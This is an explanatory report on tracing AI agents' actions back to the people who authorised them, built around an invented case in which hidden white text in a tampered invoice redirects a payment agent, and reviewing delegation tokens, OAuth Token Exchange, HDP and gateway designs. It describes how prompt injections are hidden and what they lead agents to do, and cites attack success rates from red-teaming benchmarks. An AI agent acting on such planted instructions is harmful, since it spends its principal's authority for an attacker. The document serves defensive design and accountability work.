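# Tracing AI agents' actions to the people who authorised them when an agent is manipulated mid-task

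## What is being traced, and what manipulation changes

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to carry out tasks by operating other software. It reads email, searches files, writes to databases and makes payments. It can do these things because a person or an organisation has given it authority to act for them. For example, a bank executes an agent's transfer because the agent is acting for someone entitled to order it. Tracing an agent's action means working back from the action to the person or organisation whose authority the agent used. When the agent does what its owner asked, this mostly requires decent records. It becomes hard when an outsider redirects the agent mid-task, for example with a few lines of text in an email the agent has to read. The records still lead to whoever gave the agent its authority, even though they wanted something else, and the outsider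 may not appear in the records at all.

### How an agent works through a task

A task begins with an instruction in ordinary language. The software around the model puts that instruction into the context window, the text the model takes in before producing its next output. The window also holds standing instructions from the company that runs the agent and descriptions of the available tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes the cycle that follows. The model outputs a structured request to use a tool, for example to open a mailbox. The host software executes the request and returns the result to the model, where it can influence the next request. An agent may repeat this cycle many times without anyone watching.

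An agent can split a larger job among sub-agents. Some systems create these on their own initiative, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together. A sub-agent often has its own context window, which holds only what the main agent passed on, so the sub-agent that sends a payment may never have had access to the email that contained the account number.

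The agent's context window is the weak point because it holds the agent's instructions and everything else the agent reads in the same form, as text. Well-written conventional software keeps commands separate from data. For example, a database stores whatever is entered in a customer's name field and does not execute it. An LLM has no such separation. Developers can mark which passages come from the user and which from outside, and they can train the model to give the user's passages priority. The six agencies recommend a "clear instruction hierarchy" of this kind. But the priority is a learned tendency, and a cleverly worded passage can overcome it.

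The developer also cannot simply forbid the agent to act on what it reads. That would protect the agent from planted instructions, but it would also prevent the agent from paying a bill, because the agent needs the invoice to know how much to send and where.

### Alice's invoice

Suppose a finance officer, Alice, authorises her agent to pay supplier invoices of up to 5,000 euros each until 6 pm. Alice is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. (Surapani and colleagues use the word more widely, for every party whose authority or accountability matters, including the agents themselves.) Alice is also acting for her employer, who owns the money.

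Alice has made a delegation, which is a grant of limited authority to an agent that remains identifiable as a separate actor. Its scope is the set of actions, resources, amounts and times that the grant covers, here supplier invoices, 5,000 euros each and a 6 pm deadline. Her company's system issues a token for the grant, a signed and usually short-lived data object that the bank checks before it allows a transfer. (These tokens are unrelated to the text fragments, also called tokens, that an LLM processes.) The main agent hands the payment work to a sub-agent together with a token for that work. The delegation chain is the ordered record of these grants, from Alice to the agent that finally acts. If Alice had instead given the agent her own password, that would have been impersonation, and the bank could not have distinguished the agent from her.

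In the afternoon, an email arrives from a genuine supplier, but an attacker has tampered with it. The visible text is an invoice for 4,800 euros that would look normal to Alice. A hidden line, in white text on a white background, includes a different bank account number and an instruction to pay into that account. The main agent reads both and passes the amount and the attacker's account number to the payment sub-agent, which presents its token to the bank. The bank finds that the signature is valid, the amount is under the limit and the deadline is still hours away, so it sends the money.

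The hidden line is a prompt injection, which is text that someone other than the principal has placed in the agent's input and that the agent follows as an instruction. Alice's agent is now a manipulated agent, because the attacker's text has changed what it chooses to do while its credentials remain valid.

The case is invented but plausible. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes a web page, found by researchers at the security company Forcepoint, that contained a PayPal link and complete instructions for transferring a fixed sum of 5,000 dollars, all addressed to agents with access to payment accounts. Attackers usually hide such text from people by shrinking it to a single pixel, making it almost transparent, or putting it in a page's comments and metadata, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection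 is taking hold in the wild* (2026).

### What the log contains

An ordinary payment log for that afternoon would contain one line, and everything in it would be true. It would record that at 14:32 the payment sub-agent, acting for Alice under a valid token with a limit of 5,000 euros, requested a transfer of 4,800 euros to a certain account, and that the bank accepted the request.

The line leaves out the email, the hidden text and the handover from the main agent to the sub-agent. It also doesn't show that the account number came from an email, or that the company's own list of suppliers has a different number for this supplier. The log would contain the same line if Alice had entered a wrong account number herself, if the model had garbled a digit, or if Alice had deliberately sent the money to a friend and meant to blame the agent later. An investigator could not tell from a log of this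 kind which of these had happened.

Sorting them out requires keeping three findings separate. The finding on authority concerns whose grant covered the act. Here it was Alice's, at least by every condition the bank could check. One can fairly object that she meant to authorise payments to suppliers and that this was not one, but the token did not specify which accounts belong to suppliers. So even the finding on authority is open to dispute when the scope a machine can test differs from the scope the person understood.

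Cause concerns whose input led to the act. Without Alice's instruction, the agent would have paid nobody. But the attacker supplied the destination, which is the part of the payment that people will dispute.

Liability concerns who must bear the loss. The 4,800 euros are gone and the supplier still wants to be paid. The loss could fall on Alice's employer, the supplier whose email the attacker altered, the bank, the company that sold the agent, or the attacker, if anyone finds him. Separate legal rules determine which of them bears it, so a court could accept that the attacker caused the payment and still leave the loss with the employer.

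Surapani and colleagues draw a similar distinction between two graphs. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom. The provenance graph records where content came from and where it can flow. Some things belong in both, such as Alice's mailbox, which her agent has permission to read and where strangers can leave text. In these terms, the payment log is a fragment of the delegation graph, while the attacker's contribution is entirely in the provenance graph. Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should consult both graphs each time an agent tries to use a tool. Anyone investigating afterwards needs both for the same reason.

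### The confused deputy

Computer scientists knew about this kind of mix-up long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 article by Hardy, tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The staff had given Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates users' code, permission to write files in its home directory so that it could record statistics on its own use. The customers' billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

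Hardy asks "Who is to blame?" and has trouble answering. The code that wrote the output to whatever file the user named was correct when it was written. He says it became wrong when someone later gave the compiler the extra permission. In his view, the compiler "serves two masters". It held some authority from the user and some from its own installation, and it had no way to specify which it was using for a given act. As the term is now used, a confused deputy is a trusted program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing the program's own authority.

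Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a variant of this, in which the agent acts on untrusted content with the authority of the human at the top of the chain. The main point of the comparison holds up well, since in both cases the permission check succeeds and the harm comes from whoever chose the target. For tracing, though, it matters that Hardy's compiler did the same thing every time, and an engineer could read its code and explain the loss. The six agencies point out in their guidance that an LLM agent can respond differently to what looks like the same prompt, so an engineer who feeds it the tampered email again may see it pay the right account.

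The type of attack used on Alice's agent dates from early 2023. People had already been overriding chatbots' instructions by typing in prompts, but the user was then the attacker, so a log that named the user identified the right person. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that someone other than the user could supply the prompt by planting instructions in material that an application was likely to retrieve. They called this indirect prompt injection. In these attacks, the user named in the log is the victim. The method worked against Bing's chat service, which ran on GPT-4, against code-completion tools, and against test applications they had built. On Bing, text hidden from the user on a web page could affect the model once the user opened the chat sidebar on that page. They also foresaw email attacks on assistants that read their owners' messages.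 They argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, so processing an untrusted document comes close to running an untrusted program.

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the American civilian cyber security agency, announced joint guidance with the National Security Agency and its Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts. One scenario in the guidance shows the problem in company finance. An organisation lets an agent handle procurement and, to reduce friction, gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The organisation reviews these permissions only once, when it installs the agent. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, uses it to gain all the agent's privileges, and alters contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. Because the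 actions run under a trusted identity, the audit logs "appear legitimate and delay detection".

The guidance uses this as a teaching example and does not present it as a real incident. It attributes the damage largely to excessive permissions, which is right for the organisation in the example. But Alice's grant was narrow, with a ceiling and a deadline, and the log of the fraudulent payment still looks just as legitimate.

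### How often the attacks succeed

Hijacking also happens outside the laboratory, so investigators cannot always take a log at face value. How far they can trust it depends a good deal on the model and on how many tries the attacker gets.

Much of the current data comes from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public contests in attacking AI models and builds tests from the results. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that one version of Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect prompt injection used 1,130 unique attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and the operation of graphical interfaces. Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces the results published in July by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A single attempt against Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 0.2% of cases. An attacker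 with 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts against Claude Opus 5 were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3% of the time, so the lower measured figure suggests that the successes are concentrated in a few weak scenarios.

In December 2026 Gray Swan began to publish such results itself, comparing many developers' models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave way within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Models with openly published weights generally did worse. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* explains that the company takes its attacks from its contests and keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them. Contestants could adapt their attacks to the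 models they faced, but a model released later probably faces attacks tuned against older models. The benchmark figures may therefore be too low for a determined attacker with time to experiment.

Anthropic's own browser test used human attackers. For the previous model, Claude Opus 4.8, the company had professional red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) work in 129 web environments held out from training, according to VentureBeat. With extended thinking on and no further safeguards, 31.5% of attacks succeeded against that model. For Opus 5 the rate was 3.70%, according to Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. Anthropic's safeguards screen what the model reads and review risky actions before they take effect. With them on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, and The Decoder covered this result enthusiastically in *Opus 5 may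 have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Still, zero out of 129 is statistically compatible with attacks succeeding in around 2% of similar scenarios, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

Attacks succeed more often when the attacker can adapt. VentureBeat reports that in a coding environment, an automated attacker that adjusted its attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with safeguards. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, trying to manipulate the agent without the user noticing. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%. Some strategies worked across 21 of the 41 tested behaviours and on several model families, so an attacker doesn't always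 need a new strategy for each target.

Malicious injections are becoming more common on the open web. Help Net Security reports that Google's repeated scans of public pages found 32% more of them in February 2026 than in November 2025, although neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated coordinated campaigns. A low success rate is only moderately reassuring, because an attacker can send the same doctored invoice to thousands of companies at almost no cost.

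All these percentages are shares of attacks. They don't measure how many disputed payments were caused by an attack, which also depends on how many attacks an agent meets and how often models and people make ordinary mistakes. When Alice's employer finds 4,800 euros missing, a benchmark can make the hidden-text explanation more or less believable, but it cannot prove it.

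## Signed delegation from a person to an agent

Computers can provide stronger evidence for authority than for the other two findings in a case like Alice's. A digital signature is a value computed from a document with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Changing a single character of the document makes the check fail. If Alice's grant has such a signature, her employer, the bank and the company that sold the agent can agree on what she allowed, which agent she authorised and when that permission ends, without having to understand the language model.

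People who design identity systems argue, with good reason, that accountability has to start with a grant of this kind. The bank must decide within seconds whether to pay. It cannot see the agent's context window, but it can check a signature, an amount and a deadline. The grant also records Alice's permissions before anyone has a motive to lie about them. Without it, Alice could later claim that she never let the agent make payments, and the vendor could claim that she let it do anything. To show that a payment departed from her wishes, an investigator needs something to compare it with. Checking for a grant also stops many simpler frauds, because a program that merely claims to act for Alice has none to present. The agent that read the tampered invoice does have a grant, but the investigator can at least use it to identify which agent's inputs to examine.

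South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, turn this view into a design. They want any service to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person granted the permissions it is using. In one of their examples of what can go wrong without such checks, a physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal treats it as the physician and opens all the patient records, including a video assessment that the agent cannot process. The agent produces a diagnosis from the text alone and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the portal had identified the agent as a text-only program, it could have called for a human review. The example involves no attacker, and the harm comes from the portal treating the agent as the physician.

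### Three tokens and their signers

The design extends two widely used standards. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give one online service limited access to data that another service holds, for example so that a calendar can read an itinerary from an airline. OpenID Connect adds a way to identify the person through an OpenID Provider, a login service that other services trust. Google and Facebook run OpenID Providers, and an employer can run its own.

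Alice would first log in to her company's OpenID Provider and register her agent there. The agent's vendor could also handle the registration in the background when she creates the agent. She would then issue the grant. When the agent contacts the bank, the bank can check three tokens:

- The user's ID token identifies Alice. The OpenID Provider issues and signs it, just as it does for an ordinary login.
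- The agent-ID token identifies the agent. It can contain anything from a bare identifier to full documentation of the agent's abilities and limitations. South and colleagues specify that the agent's owner controls the keys, but they are less explicit about who signs this token than about the other two.
- The delegation token contains the grant, and Alice signs it herself. It sets out the limits of the grant and when it expires, or an address where a service can find out whether she has withdrawn it. It also refers to the other two tokens, for example by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents.

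The bank checks Alice's signature, confirms that the delegation token refers to a valid ID token and a properly issued agent-ID token, and compares the requested payment with the scope. These references tie the grant to one person and one agent. Someone who copied Alice's delegation token could not attach it to a different agent, because the hash would no longer match. The token can also include a logging address so the bank can record what the agent did.

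Alice's own signature makes the grant hard for her to deny. But few people hold their own signing keys, and in a company, software would probably hold Alice's key and sign whenever she clicked a button. The signature would then prove only that someone logged in as Alice had clicked it. That is weaker evidence than a signature made with a key she held herself, but much stronger than a log entry that an administrator could edit.

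South and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. Alice may have to authorise the agent separately at every service it uses, much as people do when they set up a new email program. The agent could skip this by presenting the delegation token directly, but there would then be less assurance that the token was still current. The OpenID Provider could also see which services the agent visited. Model vendors such as OpenAI and Anthropic could become OpenID Providers themselves without changing anything for their users. South and colleagues encourage this because they consider the simpler alternatives insecure. For instance, a vendor could put the user's identity in the user-agent string, a line of text in which a program describes itself, but any program can fake that text.

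### From plain language to scopes

Alice would write her grant in ordinary language rather than as a data structure, for example "pay our suppliers' invoices this afternoon, nothing over 5,000 euros, and stop at six". A person or a program then has to turn this into conditions that a bank's software can test.

South and colleagues distinguish the tasks an agent may perform from the resources it may use, such as files, tools and accounts. Conventional software enforces limits on resources well, because an administrator can list them. If a policy makes a directory read-only, the operating system blocks any attempt to write to it. Open-ended tasks are much harder to list, so the policies grow long and each environment needs its own version. Plain language can describe these tasks easily, but a phrase like "sensitive data" means different things in different contexts, and an attacker can trick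 a model that has to interpret it. They therefore reject plain language as the only safeguard and use the LLM to translate it into limits on resources.

In one example, a user writes that the agent may read and write the directories about "projectAlpha" but must stay out of the financial folders. The LLM turns this into a formal policy that lists the projectAlpha directories and denies access to "financials2023". The user reviews the policy, corrects it if necessary and approves it. Ordinary software then enforces it, so the limit holds even if someone later tricks the model. A similar procedure can work between agents. If a project management agent asks an accounting agent for data, the accounting agent replies with its own formal interpretation of the limits, such as read-only access to two columns of a table of 2025 transactions, which the user or the first agent then approves.

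In Alice's case, a lot depends on how the model translates "our suppliers". It could produce a list of approved account numbers or just a category of payment. Both would look reasonable on a review screen, but only the list would have led the bank to reject the attacker's account. South and colleagues concede that users may miss subtle errors, that long policies are harder to review and that instructions can become outdated as new resources appear. They also warn that injected text could make the translating model generate a broader policy than the user wanted. They leave testing how reliably LLMs translate instructions to future work, so the proposal gives no error rate for this step.

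*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, points to the same weakness in credentials with explicit limits. Cryptography can enforce attenuation, which stops later agents from widening a scope, but the original scope may still depend on a model. Alice's signature would therefore protect the scope even if it had been mistranslated.

### Impersonation and delegation in OAuth Token Exchange

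The nearest existing standard, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), predates LLM agents. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published it as RFC 8693. The standard sets out how a program can trade one token for another. The program sends its token to an authorisation server, a service that issues tokens, which Alice's company might run itself. The server checks the token and returns a new one for the next service in line, often with a narrower scope or a shorter life. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts one minute.

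The new token can be an impersonation token, which names only Alice, or a delegation token, which names both her and the agent. A token that names only Alice is an impersonation token even if the agent doesn't have her password and the token has a tight scope and deadline.

The resulting pattern depends partly on what the program sends. A subject token identifies the person the action is for, and an actor token identifies whoever will carry it out. If the program sends only a subject token, delegation is impossible. If it sends both, the standard lets the server's policy determine whether to issue a composite token that names both parties. A company can therefore comply with the standard and still have logs that name only Alice.

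If the company chooses delegation, the token for Alice's main agent might contain these fields:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "bank",
  "sub": "alice",
  "scope": "pay-supplier-invoice-max-5000-eur",
  "exp": 1793638800,
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
}
```

The values are invented, but the fields are standard. "iss" is the issuer, and "aud" is the audience, the service that should accept the token. "exp" is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 6 pm in central Europe on 2 November 2026. The outer "sub" (subject) is the person the agent acts for, and "act" (actor) identifies the agent. Without the "act" line, this would be an impersonation token. The scope is only a label, so the company and the bank have to agree beforehand on what it means.

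When the main agent hands over the payment, the sub-agent goes through another exchange. It sends the server the token above as the subject token and its own identity token as the actor token. If the first token has a field called "may_act", which lists who may become the actor, the server can use it to decide whether to allow the handover. It then issues a new token:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
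  "aud": "bank",
  "sub": "alice",
  "scope": "pay-supplier-invoice-max-5000-eur",
  "exp": 1793638800,
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-subagent",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outermost "act" is the current actor, and earlier actors are nested inside it, with the oldest deepest. Reading from the inside out shows that Alice's authority went to the invoice agent and from there to the payment sub-agent.

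When the bank decides on access, the standard allows it to consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor, and classes earlier actors as "informational only". The bank may therefore pay because the token names Alice and the payment sub-agent and the scope and deadline are in order, but it may not refuse because the invoice agent is named in the inner entry, even if it has just learned that attackers are targeting that agent. The company's authorisation server would have to act on such a warning by declining to issue the token.

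The inner entry also contains very little, because the fields inside "act" only identify the actor. An expiry time or an audience has no meaning there. An investigator can't learn from the entry when the invoice agent handed over the work, what it was allowed to do or why it chose this sub-agent. The entry only gives the name of an agent whose records may be worth reading.

How far anyone can rely on that name depends on the server. It normally signs the token as a whole, so an outsider can't alter the nested record afterwards, but no agent signs its own step. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* argues that someone with two or more genuine delegation tokens could combine their steps into a chain that never happened, unless implementers sign each step separately. Trusting the server's record is reasonable within one company, but it is a bigger assumption when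 the chain runs through several companies and the bank deals with only the last of them.

### A token that keeps its own history

*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes a token format called Human Delegation Provenance that addresses part of this problem. Each OAuth exchange produces a new token and requires a reachable server, but an HDP token stays with the task from beginning to end. Every agent adds an entry to it, and the recipient can check the entire history without contacting anyone.

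In Alice's case, the protocol would start with her company's software and the agent framework agreeing on a session identifier, a code for this run of work. Alice then approves the task, which is the authorisation event, and the company's software, as the issuer, creates a token to record it. The token's header contains the session identifier and the times of issue and expiry. A second part identifies Alice, perhaps by her email address or a code that only her company can interpret. The scope includes her intention in plain language, the sensitivity of the data, and whether the agent may send data over the network or store it. It can also limit the tools and the number of handovers. The issuer signs all this with its private key to produce the root signature.

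The token now travels with the task. The main agent checks it and adds a hop, a signed record with a sequence number, the agent's identifier, the time and a short summary of the intended action. The payment sub-agent later adds a second hop. If r is the root signature, h₁ to hₙ are the contents of the hops and s₁ to sₙ are their signatures, then

sₙ = Sign(r, h₁, s₁, …, hₙ₋₁, sₙ₋₁, hₙ).

Each signature therefore covers the original grant and all earlier hops. If someone changed the main agent's entry after the sub-agent added its own, both signatures would fail.

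Before the last agent calls the bank's payment system, it runs seven checks in order and stops at the first failure.

| Check | What the verifier examines | Alice's case |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Whether it supports the token's format | Version 0.1 |
| Expiry | The current time against the deadline | 14:32 is before 18:00 |
| Root signature | Header, person and scope against the issuer's public key | Nobody has altered the grant |
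| Hop sequence | Gaps or duplicates in the numbering | Hops 1 and 2 are present |
| Hop signatures | Each hop together with all earlier ones | Nobody has altered the main agent's entry |
| Number of hops | The length of the chain against any maximum | Two hops, with a limit of three, say |
| Session | The token's session identifier against the current one | The token belongs to this run of work |

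The verifier needs only the issuer's public key, the session identifier and the time. For a chain of ten hops, Dalugoda puts verification at under two milliseconds and the token at four to eight kilobytes. If Alice wants to widen the scope later, the issuer creates a new token that refers to the old one. Her manager can co-authorise a payment in the same way, with a second token that refers to Alice's.

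For an investigator, an HDP token is more useful than nested "act" fields because it records a time and a stated purpose for every hop. In version 0.1, however, the issuer's key signs all the hops. Dalugoda concedes that a signature therefore shows that the issuer recorded the hop, but not that the named agent produced it. Version 0.2 is due to introduce separate keys for each agent. Until then, agents must either send every hop to the issuer for signing, which brings back the network connection that the design avoids at verification, or hold copies of the issuer's key, which would let a single compromised agent forge the whole history.

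The end of the chain is also less secure than the middle. If the sub-agent deletes its own hop before presenting the token, the shortened token still passes all seven checks, because the first hop doesn't depend on the second. Dalugoda lists removal among the changes that verification detects, but verification detects it only if a later hop remains. A recipient could detect the deletion by requiring the last hop to identify the agent making the request.

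The protocol also records Alice's scope without enforcing it. A payment of 50,000 euros would pass the seven checks, so other software would have to detect that it exceeds her limit. The checks do not cover what an agent read before it wrote its summary, which affects whether a chain can expose injected instructions.

### Identifiers without a central provider

In all these designs, an organisation that the recipient already trusts has to vouch for the parties. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, consider this a poor fit for agents. A central registrar can give each employee an email address that they are likely to keep for years, but operators can copy, modify and retire agents within seconds, on platforms that do not trust each other and share no registrar.

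They therefore build on decentralised identifiers (DIDs). The owner of a DID creates it from a public key and proves ownership by signing with the matching private key. Anyone can look up a DID to find a document with the owner's public keys and contact points. They also use verifiable credentials, where an issuer signs a claim about someone, the holder keeps it in a digital wallet, and a verifier checks it when the holder presents it. For example, Alice's employer could issue a credential stating that a certain agent may pay invoices for her, and the agent could show it to any bank that accepts the employer's signature.

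Ramil and colleagues add further layers to the agent's identity. One is a hash of the model, which links the identity to a specific piece of software. Another is a record of the agent's behaviour over time. A delegation layer ties the agent's actions to a human for a limited period. Their formal model puts humans and agents in non-overlapping classes so that a service can apply different tests to each. People would keep their existing logins, which the framework would connect to the agent's new identity.

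These layers mainly guard against dishonest operators. An operator could register a respectable agent, build up a good reputation and then secretly swap in a malicious model. The tokens for Alice's agent would not reveal such a swap, because they identify the agent by name and key. The model hash does not protect against the tampered invoice, though, because Alice's agent was still running the registered model when it paid the attacker.

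The approach also depends on central authorities more than its name suggests. Control of a DID proves only that someone has the private key. To connect the DID with Alice, the bank needs a credential from an issuer it trusts, most likely her employer in the case of a company payment. The bank would still rely on the employer's word, but it would no longer need the employer's login service to be available at payment time.

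### When Alice withdraws the grant

Suppose Alice notices something odd about the email at 14:30, two minutes before the payment, and cancels the agent's authority. Whether the cancellation stops the payment depends heavily on the design.

In the design by South and colleagues, the delegation token can include an address where the bank can check whether she has withdrawn the grant. In OAuth Token Exchange, Jones treats each exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. If the company cancels the main agent's token, the sub-agent's may stay valid unless the company has built its own way to pass on the cancellation. HDP has no revocation list. Its tokens stop working when they expire, by default after 24 hours, or when someone tries to use them in a different session. Dalugoda recommends lifetimes of minutes where security matters more.

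Systems with DIDs usually keep a shared registry, often on a blockchain, that also lists withdrawn credentials. The bank could check it without contacting Alice's employer. South and colleagues consider verifiable credentials a serious alternative to OpenID Connect, with better privacy. But they point out that credential systems would have to reproduce OpenID Connect's well-tested revocation tools at scale, which is harder if every check involves a distributed ledger.

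These differences reflect a trade-off that better engineering cannot remove. A service that verifies a token offline cannot detect anything that happened after the token was issued. An offline check at 14:32 would therefore pass, but a registry lookup would stop the payment if Alice's cancellation had reached the registry by then. For bank transfers, the lookup seems well worth the short delay. An agent on a factory floor with an unreliable connection may have to rely on short expiry times instead.

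Cancellation can also be too broad. If Alice's colleagues use the same payment sub-agent, shutting it down would block their payments too. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called VERA that revokes single links in the delegation graph. A shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent path of authority to it remains valid.

### Extending the standards or replacing them

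Standards bodies have recognised the problem but have not settled on a solution. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, has a community group on AI and identity that published a white paper on 7 October 2025. The OpenID Foundation (2026) has since described the paper as a call to action. According to Dalugoda, the paper found that current protocols work poorly when an agent creates sub-agents or represents several principals at once.

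Some engineers are trying to repair OAuth itself through Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF and which lapse after six months unless renewed. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, observe that the existing standard permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating the chain of actors. Their June 2026 draft defines six profiles, which differ in how much of the chain a recipient can see and in whether the chain is merely declared or also verified. The four authors work at Oracle, JPMorgan Chase, Telefonica and Aryaka. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a consistent way to represent actors across several kinds of token and to classify each actor by type. Both drafts, like the HDP draft, are proposals by individuals,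 and none of the three is a standard yet.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also working mostly with existing tools. In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST asked how AI agents differ from other software agents and how existing standards might need to change for them. The paper lists OAuth and OpenID Connect among the candidate standards, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards*. NIST accepted comments until 2 April, and Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counts more than 600 formal responses.

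Two posts on NIST's blog followed. In *Back to the Future*, published on 27 August, Fisher (2026) and Ryan Galluzzo argued that agents need a strong identity foundation. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a detailed account in Japanese, reports that they warn against lending agents a person's own credentials and against long-lived access keys. For companies, they recommend building on existing standards and mention a newer draft, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant. It would let a company's login service vouch for Alice to another organisation's authorisation server, which could spare her some of the repeated sign-ins that South and colleagues worried about. For consumers, how a service should distinguish a person from that person's agent is still an open question.

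The second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), appeared on 27 October and set out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have an identity distinct from the people it works for, and investigators should be able to trace it to whoever launched it. In Alice's case, a record would also have to name her, because her company's IT department may have launched the agent while the authority to pay came from her. Under the principles, access should also be minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet all ten, and it plans to demonstrate working systems and publish a practical guide. It treats delegation as only one part of the defence against a confused deputy. The defence also requires minimal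 privileges, a separation between what an agent may do and what it decides to try, and deterministic access decisions.

Supporters of extending existing standards can point to years of testing and the many software products and services that already accept OAuth tokens. Ramil and colleagues reply that login systems for people and fixed credentials for infrastructure do not suit software that anyone can copy. SpruceID, a digital credentials company, proposed in its comments to NIST that the agency build a demonstration to compare the two approaches on scalability, security and operating effort. The company has a commercial interest in the outcome, but the comparison is sensible.

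The approaches can also be combined, and South and colleagues expect that this will often be the most practical solution, for example by embedding a verifiable credential in an agent-ID token. Dalugoda argues that existing standards leave a gap, but still presents HDP as a complement to OAuth. For payments within one company, extending OAuth seems the better choice, because the company already runs a login service and can cancel a grant there. Credentials that work without a shared provider are more useful when an agent crosses between organisations with no common login service.

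Most agents in use have adopted neither. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Dalugoda cites, surveyed 30 deployed agent systems and found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically.

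## Limiting what an agent may do in a person's name

In Alice's case, the money goes to the attacker even though every signature is valid. Developers can try to make the model harder to fool, but many designers of access controls prefer to assume that an attacker will eventually fool it. They want to preserve the link between Alice and her agent's acts by letting the agent do very little beyond what she granted. If the agent can pay only her company's suppliers, a payment in her name will at least go to a payee she recognises, whatever the agent has read.

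*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) treats the damage from prompt injection as a problem of what the agent is authorised to do, as well as how well the model resists. An agent that can't send external email can't be manipulated into emailing confidential documents to a stranger, however the planted instruction is worded.

The argument for enforcing limits in software still applies if models keep improving. Every model in He and Zharmagambetov's public contest failed at least occasionally, and a company whose agent reads thousands of outside documents a week has to expect some failures. Software that checks payments against a list of permitted bank accounts rejects unlisted accounts every time. Such limits are also easier to inspect, because an auditor can read the list of accounts, whereas nobody can list every sentence that would mislead a model.

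### Putting the check outside the model

In many deployments, the agent's limits are part of its instructions, for example "always ask before deleting", so planted text can override them. Muruaga concludes that the model should have no part in enforcing its own limits.

The alternative is a gateway, which is ordinary software between the agent and the services it uses. When the model outputs a request to use a tool, the gateway checks it against the rules for this session and either forwards or refuses it. An attacker who controls the model's output can send the gateway any request but cannot change the gateway's rules.

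*Progent* (2025) describes a system that enforces such rules on tool calls and explains why these are easier to check than the text an agent reasons over, which has no fixed form. A tool call consists of a tool's name and arguments of known types, such as an amount and an account number, so a program can test it against fixed rules. The system blocks any call that matches none of its rules.

The underlying principle, complete mediation, is much older than language models. It means checking every access when it happens, not just once at login. Surapani and colleagues apply it to each tool call, and they list runtime enforcement as one of the main unresolved gaps.

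### Narrowing authority at each handover

Alice's main agent gives the payment to a sub-agent, so her limits have to survive the handover. Attenuation is the rule that each further grant in a chain may narrow the scope but never widen it. If S₀ is Alice's own authority and Sᵢ is the scope after the i-th grant, the rule requires

Sₙ ⊆ Sₙ₋₁ ⊆ … ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₀.

Everything the last agent may do is then something Alice could have done herself.

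*AgentCap* (2026) turns this into conditions that a program can test. It uses capability tokens, which specify what the holder may do as well as who the holder is. When one agent derives a token for another, the new token must keep the same action and resource, allow no more calls, and expire no later. It must also allow fewer further handovers, so the chain eventually ends. For example, the main agent's token might allow ten payments before 18:00 and two further handovers. It could give the sub-agent a token for one payment before 15:00 with one further handover, but not a token that lasts until 19:00.

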